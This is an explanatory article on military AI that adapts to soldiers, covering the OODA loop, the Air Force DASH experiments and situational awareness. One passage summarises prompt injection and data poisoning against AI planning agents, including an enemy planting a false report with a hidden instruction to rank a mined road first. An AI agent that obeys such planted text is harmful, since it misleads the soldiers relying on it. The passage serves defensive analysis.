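# Military AI that adapts to individual soldiers: teamwork, situational awareness and the OODA loop

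## What it means for military AI to adapt to a soldier

The US Army and its suppliers are building artificial intelligence to work beside individual soldiers. Some of it runs in a headset and marks possible threats, some proposes plans, and some steers drones and ground robots that their users can correct. Nicholas Waytowich, a machine-learning scientist at the Army Research Laboratory, told the defence writer Kris Osborn that he wanted AI that "does not break down when it encounters a new situation", and that he wanted to "get that technology to adapt to the soldier". Designers often describe such systems with the OODA loop, the American officer John Boyd's account of how a person or force repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts in a contest.

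An AI system can achieve either of Waytowich's two goals without the other, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Coping with new situations requires generalisation, which means performing well in situations, or with partners, that were absent from training. Adapting to the individual means changing the system's behaviour based on data about one particular user. Software that recognises vehicles as well in snow as in desert generalises, even if it treats every soldier alike. A route planner that has learned one sergeant's habits has adapted to the individual, but it may still fail in unfamiliar terrain such as jungle.

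Waytowich said both were still far off. He told Osborn that AI was still "brittle" and usually needed a team of engineers in the background to keep it from failing. He wanted soldiers to be able to adapt it themselves in the field. Osborn also interviewed J. Corde Lane, then the laboratory's director of human research and engineering, who put more emphasis on the soldier. "Data never seen cannot be learned," Lane said, so the AI has to work with a soldier who has the whole mission in mind. He also expected soldiers to change how they work as the machines change.

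### A squad leader on patrol

In a hypothetical mission, a squad leader takes eight soldiers on foot towards a village that may hold an enemy position. Her headset has a see-through display, where target cueing software draws a box around a figure on a roof. Target cueing, which the military calls aided target recognition, marks possible targets in a soldier's view or sensor feed. A small drone flies ahead and sends back video. On a computer she carries, a planning assistant compares two courses of action, or candidate plans for the task. One follows the road, which is quicker, and the other follows the ditch beside it, which gives better cover. She can spare only a few seconds for any of this.

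Parts of the scene have already taken place in training. *Soldier Borne Mission Command Surrogate System C1M1 2025* (Montanaro, 2025), a series of captioned Army photographs, records an exercise at Camp Beauregard, Louisiana, in August 2025. A company of the 10th Mountain Division wore a stand-in for Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC), the Army's current programme for soldier-worn displays. On two reconnaissance missions, the company identified targets and deployed reconnaissance drones through the system. A platoon leader used the device while talking to his squad leaders by radio. According to Montanaro, all the soldiers planned and carried out the mission with 3D maps in their displays.

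The match with the imagined patrol is only partial. Montanaro credits the soldiers with identifying the targets and mentions no software that picked them out. He is also writing for the Army's public affairs office, and he gives no error count or comparison with a company that didn't have the device. The planning assistant Lane imagined, which could tell a commander that a certain route would burn more fuel but be safer, is further from use. The closest match in the laboratory's own account of its work, the U.S. Army's *Army advances research in robotics, AI and autonomy* (2025), is a toolkit, still a research project, with which soldiers and autonomous systems plan, carry out and review a mission together.

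### Four meanings of "adaptive"

Suppliers and scientists use "adaptive" for at least four different things, and the squad leader would experience each of them differently.

The simplest form of adaptation is a setting the user chooses. Before a patrol, a squad leader sets her headset to mark only figures within 300 metres, and at the edge of the village she clears the display. The software applies her settings but doesn't learn from them. Prototype equipment already works this way. In DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army’s Soldier Borne Mission Command program*, Quay Barnett, who runs the defence company's warfighter systems business, described the controls of its SBMC headset. A short hold on a button brings up quick information, a long hold brings up more detail, and letting go removes it. Another control returns the wearer to a plain view of the world. Barnett said some functions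 that once took about 21 clicks now take two. These controls make the device easier to use, but the squad leader still has to know what she needs. A filter that suited open fields may hide a marker she would want among houses.

Equipment could also respond automatically to the user's current state. For example, if sensors detect that a soldier is sprinting and her pulse has jumped, the display could hide its messages and map but keep an arrow towards cover. The messages and map would return once she had stopped and caught her breath, and the system would store nothing about her. Lane told Osborn that such adaptation would be useful because soldiers under fire need different types of information. He described a research goal of building systems that would "self-adapt to Soldiers' needs". Neither Barnett's account of the Anduril prototypes nor Montanaro's descriptions of the surrogate include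 a function that reads the wearer's condition.

A lasting model learned from one user takes longer to build. Over a month of patrols, the planning assistant records which routes the squad leader picks, learns that she accepts slower routes for better cover, and starts listing covered routes first. A different squad leader using the same software would see a different list. Army work on this kind of adaptation is still only research. The best-known example is Waytowich's drone, which learns to land on a tank from one person's demonstrations and corrections. It fits only loosely, because the corrections teach the drone a task, and the next operator can use that skill without much trouble. A model of the squad leader would instead hold facts about her, such as her preferences and reaction speed, and could be wrong as soon as someone else picked up the headset. The laboratory's planning toolkit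 also deals with the task rather than the user. Soldiers use it to find out when and why a robot deviates from the plan, then correct the robot's behaviour through what the laboratory calls human-guided machine learning.

Finally, a developer can retrain a system on feedback from many users. If a hundred squads report that the headset keeps marking scarecrows as riflemen, engineers can add the images to the training data and send out a new version. The squad leader's markers then behave differently, even though she never complained. The closest thing in the prototypes is a slower process run by people. Soldiers from the 75th Ranger Regiment tried Anduril's equipment at the company's Seattle test site around the start of August 2026, and Anduril is working their comments into its next design. Barnett described changes to hardware, menus and controls, but did not mention retraining a model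 on the Rangers' data. The Rangers' opinions are also hard to judge from outside, because in mid-August Anduril was still waiting for the Army's permission to quote them.

Under the definition above, a system adapts to the individual if it responds to the user's state or uses a model learned from that one user. A setting the soldier chooses does not qualify, because the soldier does the adapting. Retraining on everyone's feedback does not qualify either, because it fits the product to soldiers in general and could make it worse for an unusual one. Only these last two kinds have counterparts in the Army's prototypes. The first two, which would meet Waytowich's wish for technology that adapts to the soldier, are still in the laboratory.

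### The equipment in late 2026

SBMC is the successor to the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), a headset that began as a version of Microsoft's HoloLens. Nearly 10,000 IVAS units that never reached the field are going into storage, according to *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The new effort has two parts, according to Halldale's *The Week that SBMC Industry Teams Began Forming Up*. SBMC proper covers the displays and small computers that soldiers wear. A companion programme, SBMC-Architecture, supplies the open software platform that connects these devices to each other and to Army units. Anduril has work in both.

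The Army signed the first hardware agreements in September 2025, the month after the exercise in Louisiana. Anduril's was worth $159 million and that of Rivet, a startup, was worth $195 million, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards more than $350M in contracts for Soldier Borne Mission Command* (2025). A third supplier, Elbit America, received a $120.5 million contract in March 2026, which the company announced in ASDNews' *Elbit America Awarded US Army Contract to Establish a New Class* (2026). Defense Daily's *Army Taps Elbit America To Join SBMC Development Effort* reported that a company official said Elbit America would deliver and test prototypes within the year.

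Anduril's phase-one set consists of display glasses developed with Meta and Oakley, a body-worn computer, a battery, a hand controller and a bar of night-vision and thermal sensors that folds down over the glasses after dark. The display weighs about 110 grams. Barnett said the company does not believe the fold-down bar is the right solution for night use. Phase two replaces it with digital night vision, which puts a small screen close to the eye. Anduril expects this to widen the field of view by about 70 per cent over current night-vision devices. It would also let the wearer see the same overlays at night as during the day, which matters for a squad leader who depends on markers and maps.

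The fullest public description of what appears in the display concerns the surrogate. According to Montanaro, it combined low-light and thermal sensors, 3D maps, a data radio and instant messaging, and soldiers used it to share plans, live and recorded video, pictures and waypoints. These functions show a soldier more and let her share more, but none of them requires the system to have any information about her.

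Rivet chose a lighter form, toughened smart glasses called the Hard Spec. Its chief executive, Dave Marra, said the company had delivered its first 70 prototypes by October 2026 (Terrill, 2026, *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*). Barnett put the number of Anduril's phase-one sets in the "low hundreds", but Anduril later said that it still owns them and that they were not formal deliveries under the contract. He also spoke of several hundred phase-two sets. Anduril corrected this to 170 prototypes and said the total would eventually be in the "hundreds", including initial production for testing. So a few hundred sets exist, and Anduril probably owns most of them.

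According to Barnett, tests of Anduril's phase-two design should begin in late January or early February 2027, and the Army could choose among the suppliers and award a production contract in fiscal year 2028, which starts in October 2027. The Army may not keep to these dates. The Congressional Research Service's *Army’s Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)* (2026) cites reports that the 2025 contracts cover an 18-month prototyping sprint, which would end around March 2027, soon after the new tests begin. The Army had not published a total cost as of July 2026. Defense Daily's *HASC Wants Closer Look At Army’s SBMC Program* reports that members of the House Armed Services Committee support the programme but want an audit of how the Army is buying it, to avoid the missteps of IVAS.

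Anduril is also looking for buyers abroad. In November 2025 its Australian subsidiary showed EagleEye, the AI-based helmet designed to meet the SBMC requirements, at an exhibition in Canberra. In Majumdar's *Anduril promotes new AI-based combat helmet for Australia*, David Goodrich, who heads the subsidiary, suggested that the helmet could suit two Australian programmes, Land 300 for close combat and Land 4140 for communications and decision-making. This was a sales pitch, and Australia had not ordered anything. As a first step, Goodrich proposed that the Australian forces combine data from the systems their foot soldiers carry into "a common experience". The pooled data could be used to retrain the AI on feedback from many users, but that alone would not adapt a helmet to its wearer.

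### Promises and delivered functions

The suppliers describe something much closer to a companion than the equipment has been so far. When Anduril announced EagleEye in October 2025, its founder Palmer Luckey said the company was giving service members "a new teammate" rather than a new tool, and spoke of an AI partner embedded in the display (SatNews, 2025). Ten months later, Barnett listed voice activation among the features Anduril was developing with its own research money, outside the Army's specification. He thought that body-worn frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, could bring far more than the programme had originally asked for, and he expected advanced software to arrive in 2027. By his account, most of what might make the headset resemble a partner was still to come when the Rangers tried it.

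It is harder to tell whether target cueing has been delivered. Anduril, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, says its Lattice software platform can "detect, track, and classify every object of interest in an operator's vicinity". If Lattice did that reliably, the box around the figure on the roof would be a delivered function. But this is a supplier's description and gives no error rate, and detecting every object of interest would be difficult in a village with smoke, animals and people behind curtains. Elbit America's announcement went further and described future soldiers who "decide in milliseconds, and act with absolute certainty". People do not make considered decisions in milliseconds, and no sensor provides certainty, so the phrase is best read as advertising.

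Plans for controlling drones are also ahead of practice. Defense One's *Army picks startup Rivet to build AI-enabled soldier glasses* (2025) described the hope of letting front-line troops command whole swarms by voice. Marra now goes further, describing a soldier who would command an AI agent, a program that carries out a task through its own series of steps, which would in turn command the robots and drones. In the Louisiana exercise, however, the soldiers tasked the drones themselves.

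## The OODA loop as a design frame

Designers use Boyd's OODA loop to work out where software, such as a squad leader's planning assistant, belongs in a soldier's work. Most soldiers and engineers know the loop as a circle of four steps (observe, orient, decide, act). Near the end of his life, Boyd drew a more complicated version in which orientation is central and many actions need no separate decision. Engineers who start from the circle tend to look for ways to complete the steps faster, while those who start from Boyd's later drawing have more reason to check whether the soldier understands the situation and whether the software represents it correctly.

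### Boyd's own sketch

Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot who later advised the Pentagon, talked about OODA loops for almost twenty years before he defined one on paper. Chet Richards, who turned Boyd's pencil draft into a computer graphic in 1995, recounts this in Slightly East of New's *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing*. In the 319 slides Boyd had made before then, Richards found the bare phrase "OODA loop" on only five pages, and no definition on any of them. The two men argued mostly about which way the arrows inside the orientation part of the drawing should point. Boyd finished revising in January 1996 and died the next year. Richards guesses that Boyd would have kept changing the drawing if he had lived.

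Boyd's *The Essence of Winning & Losing* (1995) sets out four elements: observation, orientation, decision and action. Observation takes in outside information, unfolding circumstances and the effects of one's own actions on the surroundings. For the squad leader, these might be a radio report, a figure appearing on a roof, and whether the figure ducks when her drone flies over.

Boyd divided orientation into five parts, each linked to all the others: cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experience, new information, and a process he called "analyses and synthesis". The squad leader's army has taught her to think of a rooftop as a firing position. She also has an inborn startle response, remembers a patrol on which the man on the roof was mending a water tank, and has new information from the radio report. Through analysis and synthesis, she can take these pieces apart and recombine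 them into a new idea, for example that the man is a lookout for smugglers. Boyd held that without this process people cannot develop new ways of acting in unfamiliar situations. This process is the human counterpart of generalisation, which Waytowich found lacking in AI.

Boyd labelled the decision a hypothesis and the action a test. If the squad leader chooses the ditch, she is assuming that nobody in the village can see into it, and she will find out whether she was right when she walks along it. In Boyd's diagram, feedback lines carry the results back to observation.

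Two further arrows leave orientation, both labelled "implicit guidance and control". One goes straight to action, skipping the decision. When shots come from the village, the squad drops to the ground without waiting for an order, because the soldiers have drilled it. The other goes back to observation. The squad leader scans rooflines and ignores the goats without deciding to each time. In Boyd's summary, "orientation shapes observation, shapes decision, shapes action", and feedback shapes orientation in turn.

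Richards (2020), in *Boyd's OODA Loop*, argues that in a fight people should mostly go directly from orientation to action. He thinks they still choose among possible actions, but do so within orientation, using mental models to predict what each action will bring about. The slower route, through an explicit hypothesis and a test, develops new actions that people can later perform without deliberating. For example, a squad that meets small attack drones for the first time has to work out a response, try it and correct it, and with enough practice the response becomes a drill. Richards wants both processes to run at the same time, including under fire.

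The arrow back to observation has a drawback, because people notice what fits their existing picture, which strengthens the picture and further narrows what they notice. Richards reports that strategists call this "incestuous amplification", and he thinks a group can hardly correct it from within, since all the data its members collect seem to support their view.

### The patrol on both diagrams

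The circle has no such arrows. A note in the US Marine Corps manual *Warfighting*, reproduced in Tom Kratman's *Indirectly Mistaken Decision Cycles*, describes a person who observes, orients, decides and then acts, creating a new situation that starts the process again. Boyd is partly responsible for this version. According to Richards, he described the loop informally in much the same way at his briefings, and saw the problems with a strict sequence only over the years.

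The choice of diagram changes where the patrol's equipment belongs.

| What happens on the patrol | On the four-step circle | In Boyd's sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Target cueing draws a box around the figure on the roof | Observe | Observation and orientation: the software has already classified the figure, and the box draws her eye to it |
| The squad leader limits markers to figures within 300 metres | Observe | Guidance from her orientation to observation |
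| The drone sends back video | Observe | Observation, guided by whoever chose the drone's route |
| The planning assistant ranks the road and the ditch | Decide | Orientation, because the ranking weighs speed against cover; each plan is also a hypothesis |
| The squad takes the ditch | Act | A test, with results that feed back to observation |
| The squad drops to the ground under fire | All four steps in turn | Guidance from orientation straight to action |

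Target cueing moves the furthest. The circle treats it as an aid to the eyes, like binoculars, but the software also selects which figures to box, because engineers trained it to treat certain shapes as possible threats. *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, from JAPCC, a NATO-linked centre for air power, places recognising an image under observing and working out what the thing is for under orienting. By that distinction, labelling a figure "person" is close to observing, while labelling it "threat" is part of orienting. The squad leader then has to reconcile her own orientation with one that the developers formed months earlier, without having seen this village.

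The sketch also reveals a kind of interface design mistake that the circle hides. Suppose the headset detects gunfire and asks the soldier to confirm before it alerts the squad. In Boyd's terms, the designer has added an explicit decision to a path that worked because it had none. The confirmation step looks prudent on the circle because a decision should come before an action there.

Adapting to the individual creates the opposite problem. A planning assistant that has learned to list the squad leader's favoured covered routes first saves her time on most days. But it also presents her own preference to her as advice, and after a month she may rarely look at the roads. The software then helps create the self-confirming pattern Richards warns about.

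### Does the faster loop win?

The case for military AI often rests on treating the OODA loop as a circle that one side can complete faster than the other. The Marine Corps note attributes to Boyd the view that whoever completes the cycle faster "gains an advantage that increases with each cycle". In *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*, Stephen Robinson repeats the historian Martin van Creveld's image of a chess player who gets one move for every two the opponent makes. Price (2023) finds the same idea in Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services. On this view, a force that can "turn inside" the enemy's decision cycle makes the enemy start again. If AI makes one side quicker, that side should win more often.

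This argument holds only if several things are true. Fighting must consist of cycles that can be shortened. Faster software must shorten the whole cycle, including the parts that people still carry out. The AI's understanding of the situation must be about as good as the understanding it replaces, and its sensor data must be genuine. A shorter cycle must also hurt the enemy.

#### Whether there is a cycle to shorten

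Jim Storr, a British officer, wrote in a passage that Richards quotes, "There is no OODA loop." An army division apparently needs 24 hours to carry out an operation and at least 12 to plan one, so a full loop should take at least 36 hours. Yet in the Gulf War and other operations, divisions reacted far faster than that. Storr concluded that forces observe, orient and act continuously, and make decisions only now and then.

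Richards accepts nearly all of this as a criticism of the circle. He replies that Boyd never included the circle in any of his works, and that the parts run continuously in the sketch. He adds an objection from the psychologist Gary Klein that a process that must pass through every stage before action is too slow and too easy to disrupt.

The reply answers the criticism of Boyd but does little to support the speed argument, because AI can't shorten lap times if there are no laps. However the loop is drawn, Richards also defines getting "inside" an opponent's loop largely by its results, such as confusion, panic and paralysis, so it is hard to tell beforehand whether a new tool will achieve this. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) describes related complaints from critics, including that nobody could prove the theory false. James Johnson, who studies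 military technology at the University of Aberdeen, defends the loop as a helpful analogy. A writer for the Australian Army Research Centre similarly warns against treating it as an accurate model of war or command.

Whether the OODA loop fits even air combat, where it originated, is disputed. Storr used interviews with fighter aces to argue that it does not. In *Beakley on Boyd, Aerial Combat and the OODA Loop*, Beakley replies that the Second World War was a special case because fights involved so many aircraft that many kills came without one pilot seeing the other.

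Storr's objection is weaker for a squad leader than for a division. A squad leader facing one figure on a roof has a few seconds to respond and goes through something like a single pass of the loop, so it makes sense to measure how long each part takes her.

#### What a faster decision saves

In a hypothetical example, a soldier needs 60 seconds to observe, 120 to orient, 90 to decide and 30 to act, for a total of 300 seconds. A planning assistant cuts the decision from 90 seconds to 5. The decision is 18 times faster, but the whole loop still takes 215 seconds, 28 per cent less than before. Even an instant decision would save only 30 per cent, because the other steps would still take 210 seconds.

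Now suppose that she sometimes misreads the scene and has to start again. If each pass has a chance *p* of failing in this way, she needs 1/(1 − *p*) passes on average, since a repeat can fail too. The expected time with the assistant is therefore 215/(1 − *p*) seconds. At *p* = 0.28 she needs about 1.39 passes, which take 299 seconds, and the gain is gone. The break-even point is

*p* = 1 − 215/300 ≈ 0.28,

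which is the same as the share of time saved. A tool that saves a tenth of the time can afford to cause repeats in only a tenth of the passes.

This comparison favours the slow method, because it assumes she never misreads the scene without the assistant. If she already had to repeat one pass in ten, the slow method would take 333 seconds on average, and the two methods would take equally long if she failed on about 35 per cent of passes with the assistant. If the assistant left her error rate unchanged, she would keep the full 28 per cent saving. The arithmetic therefore shows how many extra misreadings a given time saving can offset.

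It also counts only time. She loses a few seconds if she notices a misreading at once, but she cannot redo the pass once somebody has fired at a man mending a water tank. If she spent the 85 saved seconds on orientation, each pass would again take 300 seconds, but she would have 205 seconds instead of 120 to make sense of the scene. A designer who focuses mainly on cycle time would not record that as an improvement.

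#### Whether the software can orient

Johnson's paper makes the fullest argument that it can't. He argues that machine learning predicts by projecting patterns from past data, so its predictions get worse where data is sparse, poor or deliberately falsified, as it is in war. The enemy also tries to change the rules, so a system that has learned the old ones may give outdated answers with high confidence. People can infer the best explanation from a few clues and notice the limits of their own thinking. Johnson doesn't consider human judgement reliable, given its biases and blind spots, but he thinks experience, culture and emotion give people a "sporting chance" in conditions where an algorithm has little to go on.

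Software lacks human orientation in Boyd's sense because it has no genetic heritage and no memory of combat. Experiments are needed to show whether it therefore judges the situation in a village worse than a tired soldier does. The systems Johnson discusses include game players such as DeepMind's StarCraft II program, which worked within fixed rules. He judged that such systems do well at narrow, routine tasks and poorly in dynamic combat. The Air Force has since tested planning tools on problems that were new to them, and the best tools did much better than people.

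Johnson's warning about the boundary between person and machine has held up better. He expects any division in which AI predicts and the commander judges to blur, because soldiers who are stressed and short of time hand more of their thinking to the machine. He links this to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence contradicts it. If the squad leader reads only the top line of a ranked list before selecting the ditch, most of the orienting has happened in the software, even though she pressed the button.

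An assistant that learned from her would narrow the gap only a little, because a log of her routes records her choices but not her reasons. For example, she may have preferred the ditch in April because of a machine gun that is no longer there.

#### Whether the observations are genuine

In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025), security specialist Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan raise a different difficulty, which concerns AI agents that gather information as they work, often from the internet. For Boyd's pilots, being inside an adversary's loop meant acting on current information while the adversary was still dealing with old information. An adversary can get inside an AI agent's loop more literally, by writing the material that the agent gathers.

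Schneier and Raghavan stress prompt injection most. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably separates them, so text inside a document can work as a command. On the patrol, the planning assistant might search local reports for news of the road. An enemy who knew this could post a false report that engineers had cleared the road of mines, or post one with a hidden instruction to rank the road first. Schneier and Raghavan find an opening for attack at every stage of the loop. For example, a sticker can fool a camera, and poisoned training data can distort a model's orientation months before anyone uses it.

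A faster loop doesn't help, because the system acts on the false report sooner. It may even make things worse by leaving less time for checking. The paper sums this up as a trade-off in which a designer can have only two of fast, smart and secure.

That is probably too bleak for equipment like the headset. A thermal sensor on a helmet is closer to a pilot's radar than to a web search, and Schneier and Raghavan point out that physics protected radar to some extent, though jamming and stealth sometimes defeated it. A designer can also require two different sensors to agree before a marker appears, or keep the assistant from reading unsigned messages. These checks take time, which is Schneier and Raghavan's point. Decoys fool soldiers too, but a trick that works on one copy of a program will usually work on every copy, whereas nine soldiers may not all fall for the same dummy on a roof.

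#### Whether speed hurts the enemy

Boyd valued speed and wrote that a faster tempo could leave an adversary disoriented and unable to keep up. But the closest he came to a definition of operating inside an opponent's loop was to act "more inconspicuously, more quickly, and with more irregularity", which makes speed only one of three elements.

Richards uses deception to show how the items can conflict. Someone who sets a trap wants the victim to decide quickly, before the false impression wears off. Suppose the enemy has mined the ditch and put one man on the roof, in plain view, to drive the patrol into the ditch. The target cueing marks him within a second and the assistant recommends the ditch as the covered route, so the squad reaches the mines sooner than it would have with binoculars and a paper map. In Richards's terms, the enemy is inside the squad's loop even though the squad is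 faster. He also notes that insurgents often slow a conflict down on purpose, and that commanders sometimes gain by delaying a choice until conditions improve.

In Richards's business example, Honda brought out 113 new models and Yamaha 37 during an 18-month contest for the Japanese motorcycle market. He credits Honda's win to what it learned about buyers from each round of models. If nobody had wanted the 113 models, a high tempo would only have wasted money faster. He does think that learning faster than an opponent is a sound general aim, and that high tempo helps once the opponent is confused.

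Sometimes speed matters more than almost anything else. A small drone approaching at 30 metres a second from 300 metres away arrives in ten seconds, so an automatic warning that saves four seconds could save a life. The argument for speed is strongest in cases like this, where the threat is unmistakable and the response is already a drill, and weaker in cases like the figure on the roof.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

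The best-documented tests of AI and decision speed come from the US Air Force, which has run the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series in Las Vegas since April 2025. The participants are air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces from a control centre. In each round, software teams spend about two weeks beside them building AI tools for part of their job. The Air Force has divided command into 52 separate choices, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). Each of the 2025 rounds took up one function. DASH 1 covered how to determine which actions against a given object are possible, permissible and desirable, according to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*.

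#### DASH 2: matching weapons to targets

DASH 2, in July 2025, focused on choosing the best available weapon system for an already identified target. Six companies and one Air Force team took part. The developers first watched crews do the job by hand, then built tools and tried them in 45-minute simulations while battle managers beside them gave feedback. In the final demonstrations, the organisers compared crews with and without AI.

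In the most quoted result, an algorithm produced ten courses of action in roughly eight seconds, while operators took 16 minutes to produce three. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force gave these figures in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Some of the algorithm's plans were not viable, and Claude gave the example of using a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. He blamed the short schedule, which left no time to build in checks, and expected that a person would need to vet the plans for the foreseeable future.

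That mistake is a failure of orientation. Software can pair a weapon with a target correctly in theory and still miss a fact about the current situation that makes the pairing useless.

Other officials gave different numbers. Eight seconds against 16 minutes is a 120-fold speed-up, and ten solutions against three is little more than a threefold increase. But Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many solutions. One airman said the unaided process took about ten minutes. They may have been timing different things, such as a first list of options in one case and a finished choice in another. The machines were faster, but it is uncertain by how much.

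Errors are harder to judge. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software was about as accurate as people. It projects that fixing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. A person who spent five seconds on each would need 25 minutes to read the options for one problem, longer than the crews took to write their own plans. The tools dealt with this by ranking their suggestions, and often gave reasons for the order. The battle manager therefore depends on the ranking, and would probably never see a good plan placed 40th.

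#### DASH 3: building whole courses of action

In September 2025, DASH 3 moved on to full courses of action. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part, again with seven software teams. The problems included standard ones, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft after damage to their base, and unusual ones, such as investigating an odd electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

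*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an official Air Force account, reports that people typically took about 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid, compared with 97 per cent for the best tool. Ohlund said in the account that the tools produced plans in under a minute and were up to 90 per cent faster than traditional methods, and that his team saw no hallucinations (outputs a model has made up). The best software was both faster and more often right, so the trade-off in the worked example did not arise. This is the strongest published result in favour of the speed argument, and it counts against Johnson's view that such tools are of little use outside routine work.

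Ohlund himself gave most of the reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also had to use unclassified stand-ins for the networks and data they knew. Everyone received about 20 pages of guidance and weapon statistics beforehand, which people forgot or misremembered under pressure, whereas "the computer does not forget," Ohlund said. The operators' score of 48 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how well experienced planners do at their usual work.

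The winning tool also had help from its developers, who had put all the data into a common form, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into something the algorithm could use. In Boyd's terms, people did much of the orienting before the timing began. A squad leader whose assistant has to combine a garbled radio message, an old map and a drone picture would have no such team to prepare the data.

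The comparison also sets the best of several tools against people in general. The 97 per cent figure measures the machine's recommendations, not how well a crew performs after reading, correcting and choosing among them. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an operator, called some outputs "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. Weather, which had caused problems for the DASH 2 tools, was largely missing because the simulation could not fully include it. Organisers instead announced effects such as a closed airfield themselves. DASH 3 therefore provides little evidence that the tools could now account for clouds.

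Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. If the other 12 steps take as long as before, the percentage of time saved on the whole plan is much smaller than on this step, as in the patrol arithmetic. Ohlund also said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

#### The rounds of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three tools in an experiment called MASH, in which Space Force personnel served alongside the air battle managers. One tool identified and categorised objects, the second matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and the third generated courses of action. Different companies built the tools, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. Captain Adam Sochia said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task but could complete five or six in the same time with the tool (DefenseScoop,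 *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). Ohlund reported a marked speed-up but said the analysis was still under way.

Chaining tools adds a risk that can't be found by testing each function separately. If each of three tools were right nine times in ten, and none could catch the mistakes of the one before, the chain would be right only 73 per cent of the time. The real rates for MASH may be better or worse. A battle manager who checks the output between tools would raise the figure but lose some of the time saved by chaining them.

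According to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026), another DASH round took place in July 2026, using tools that recommended actions against targets and generated courses of action. A Space Force officer led the crew. Edwards's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (2026) dates the Air Force's fuller release to early September. That release contains no figures for speed or viability. Elizabeth Frost, who led the research laboratory's part, said the data showed that a well-designed human-machine team can free some of an operator's mental capacity.

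The aim also seems to be shifting beyond speed. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Ohlund says that the future of battle management "isn't just about accelerating our reaction time". He wants ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, in which people have to weigh one loss against another. In the July scenario, the rules of engagement changed during the exercise. That is a harder test of orientation than any 2025 round, and its results would be more useful for judging the speed argument than another comparison of seconds with minutes.

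No round has involved soldiers on foot. U.S. Space Force's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes the MASH software as "directly translatable" to the Army and other services. That may be right for an Army headquarters, but the squad leader walking towards a village works in different conditions from a battle manager, who sits at a screen among colleagues.

### What a designer can and cannot see with it

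The OODA loop is a good tool for budgeting time. A design team that timed the squad leader's four steps would find that orientation takes 120 of her 300 seconds, and might give up the planning assistant in favour of a clearer map. Dividing the work into functions also makes it testable, which is why the Air Force could take measurements in just two weeks.

The arrow in Boyd's sketch that carries feedback from what happened after the action matters a great deal for software that adapts. An assistant that only logs which route the squad leader picks gets feedback from her decision, so it will get better at predicting her choices but not at finding safe routes. Outcomes are also hard to learn from, because an uneventful walk along the ditch doesn't prove that the road was dangerous.

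The implicit paths also suggest a standard for calling a machine a teammate. Richards says that leaders can rely on unspoken guidance only with people they know as individuals, after shared training has given them a common outlook. To act on a marker without stopping to think, a squad leader needs similar familiarity with the software, including the situations in which it goes wrong. An update that changes the markers overnight reduces that familiarity, even if the new version is more accurate.

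Neither diagram shows how well each step is done. An arrow from orientation to action looks the same whether the orientation is sound or badly mistaken, so a designer needs separate measures of what a soldier has perceived, what she understands and what she expects to happen next. The diagrams also don't show who is responsible for each step. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that with a "human on the loop", the computer makes all the recommendations and also triages, prioritises and sequences them, while the person makes some final decisions. On the circle, the whole decision step still belongs to that person. The sketch makes it easier to see that sorting and ranking are part of orientation, and that the machine has taken over much of it before the person is asked for any input.

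The loop also describes one mind in a contest with another. According to Richards, only individuals have orientations in Boyd's scheme, so a squad of nine has nine of them, and the software adds whatever its developers built in. Villagers don't fit into this two-sided contest. Richards observes that methods meant to confuse and paralyse an opponent may be useless or may backfire where other people decide who wins, as customers do in business and voters in politics. Villagers have that role on many patrols. If a designer sorts every figure in the display into the squad's side or the enemy's, the display has no category for them.

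## Situational awareness and how AI changes it

Situational awareness means perceiving one's surroundings, understanding what they mean and anticipating what comes next. Unlike Boyd's loop, it gives researchers a way to check how well a soldier has made sense of a scene, because they can test it with questions that have right and wrong answers. Advocates of military AI often promise to improve it. In *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations*, for example, Hagos, El Alami and Rawat (2024) expect AI to give people "a comprehensive and dynamic understanding of the tactical situation". The experiments are less encouraging, because a machine can improve one part of awareness while leaving another unchanged or making it worse.

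### Endsley's three levels

Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force, published the standard definition of situational awareness in 1988, dividing it into perception, comprehension and projection. *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare* (Endsley and Jones, 1997) applies these levels to combat. Perception is noticing relevant things and their characteristics, such as another aircraft and its position. Comprehension is combining those observations and judging what they mean for one's goals, as when a pilot infers what enemy aircraft are trying to do from their pattern. Projection is foreseeing how those aircraft will probably attack, early enough to choose a response.

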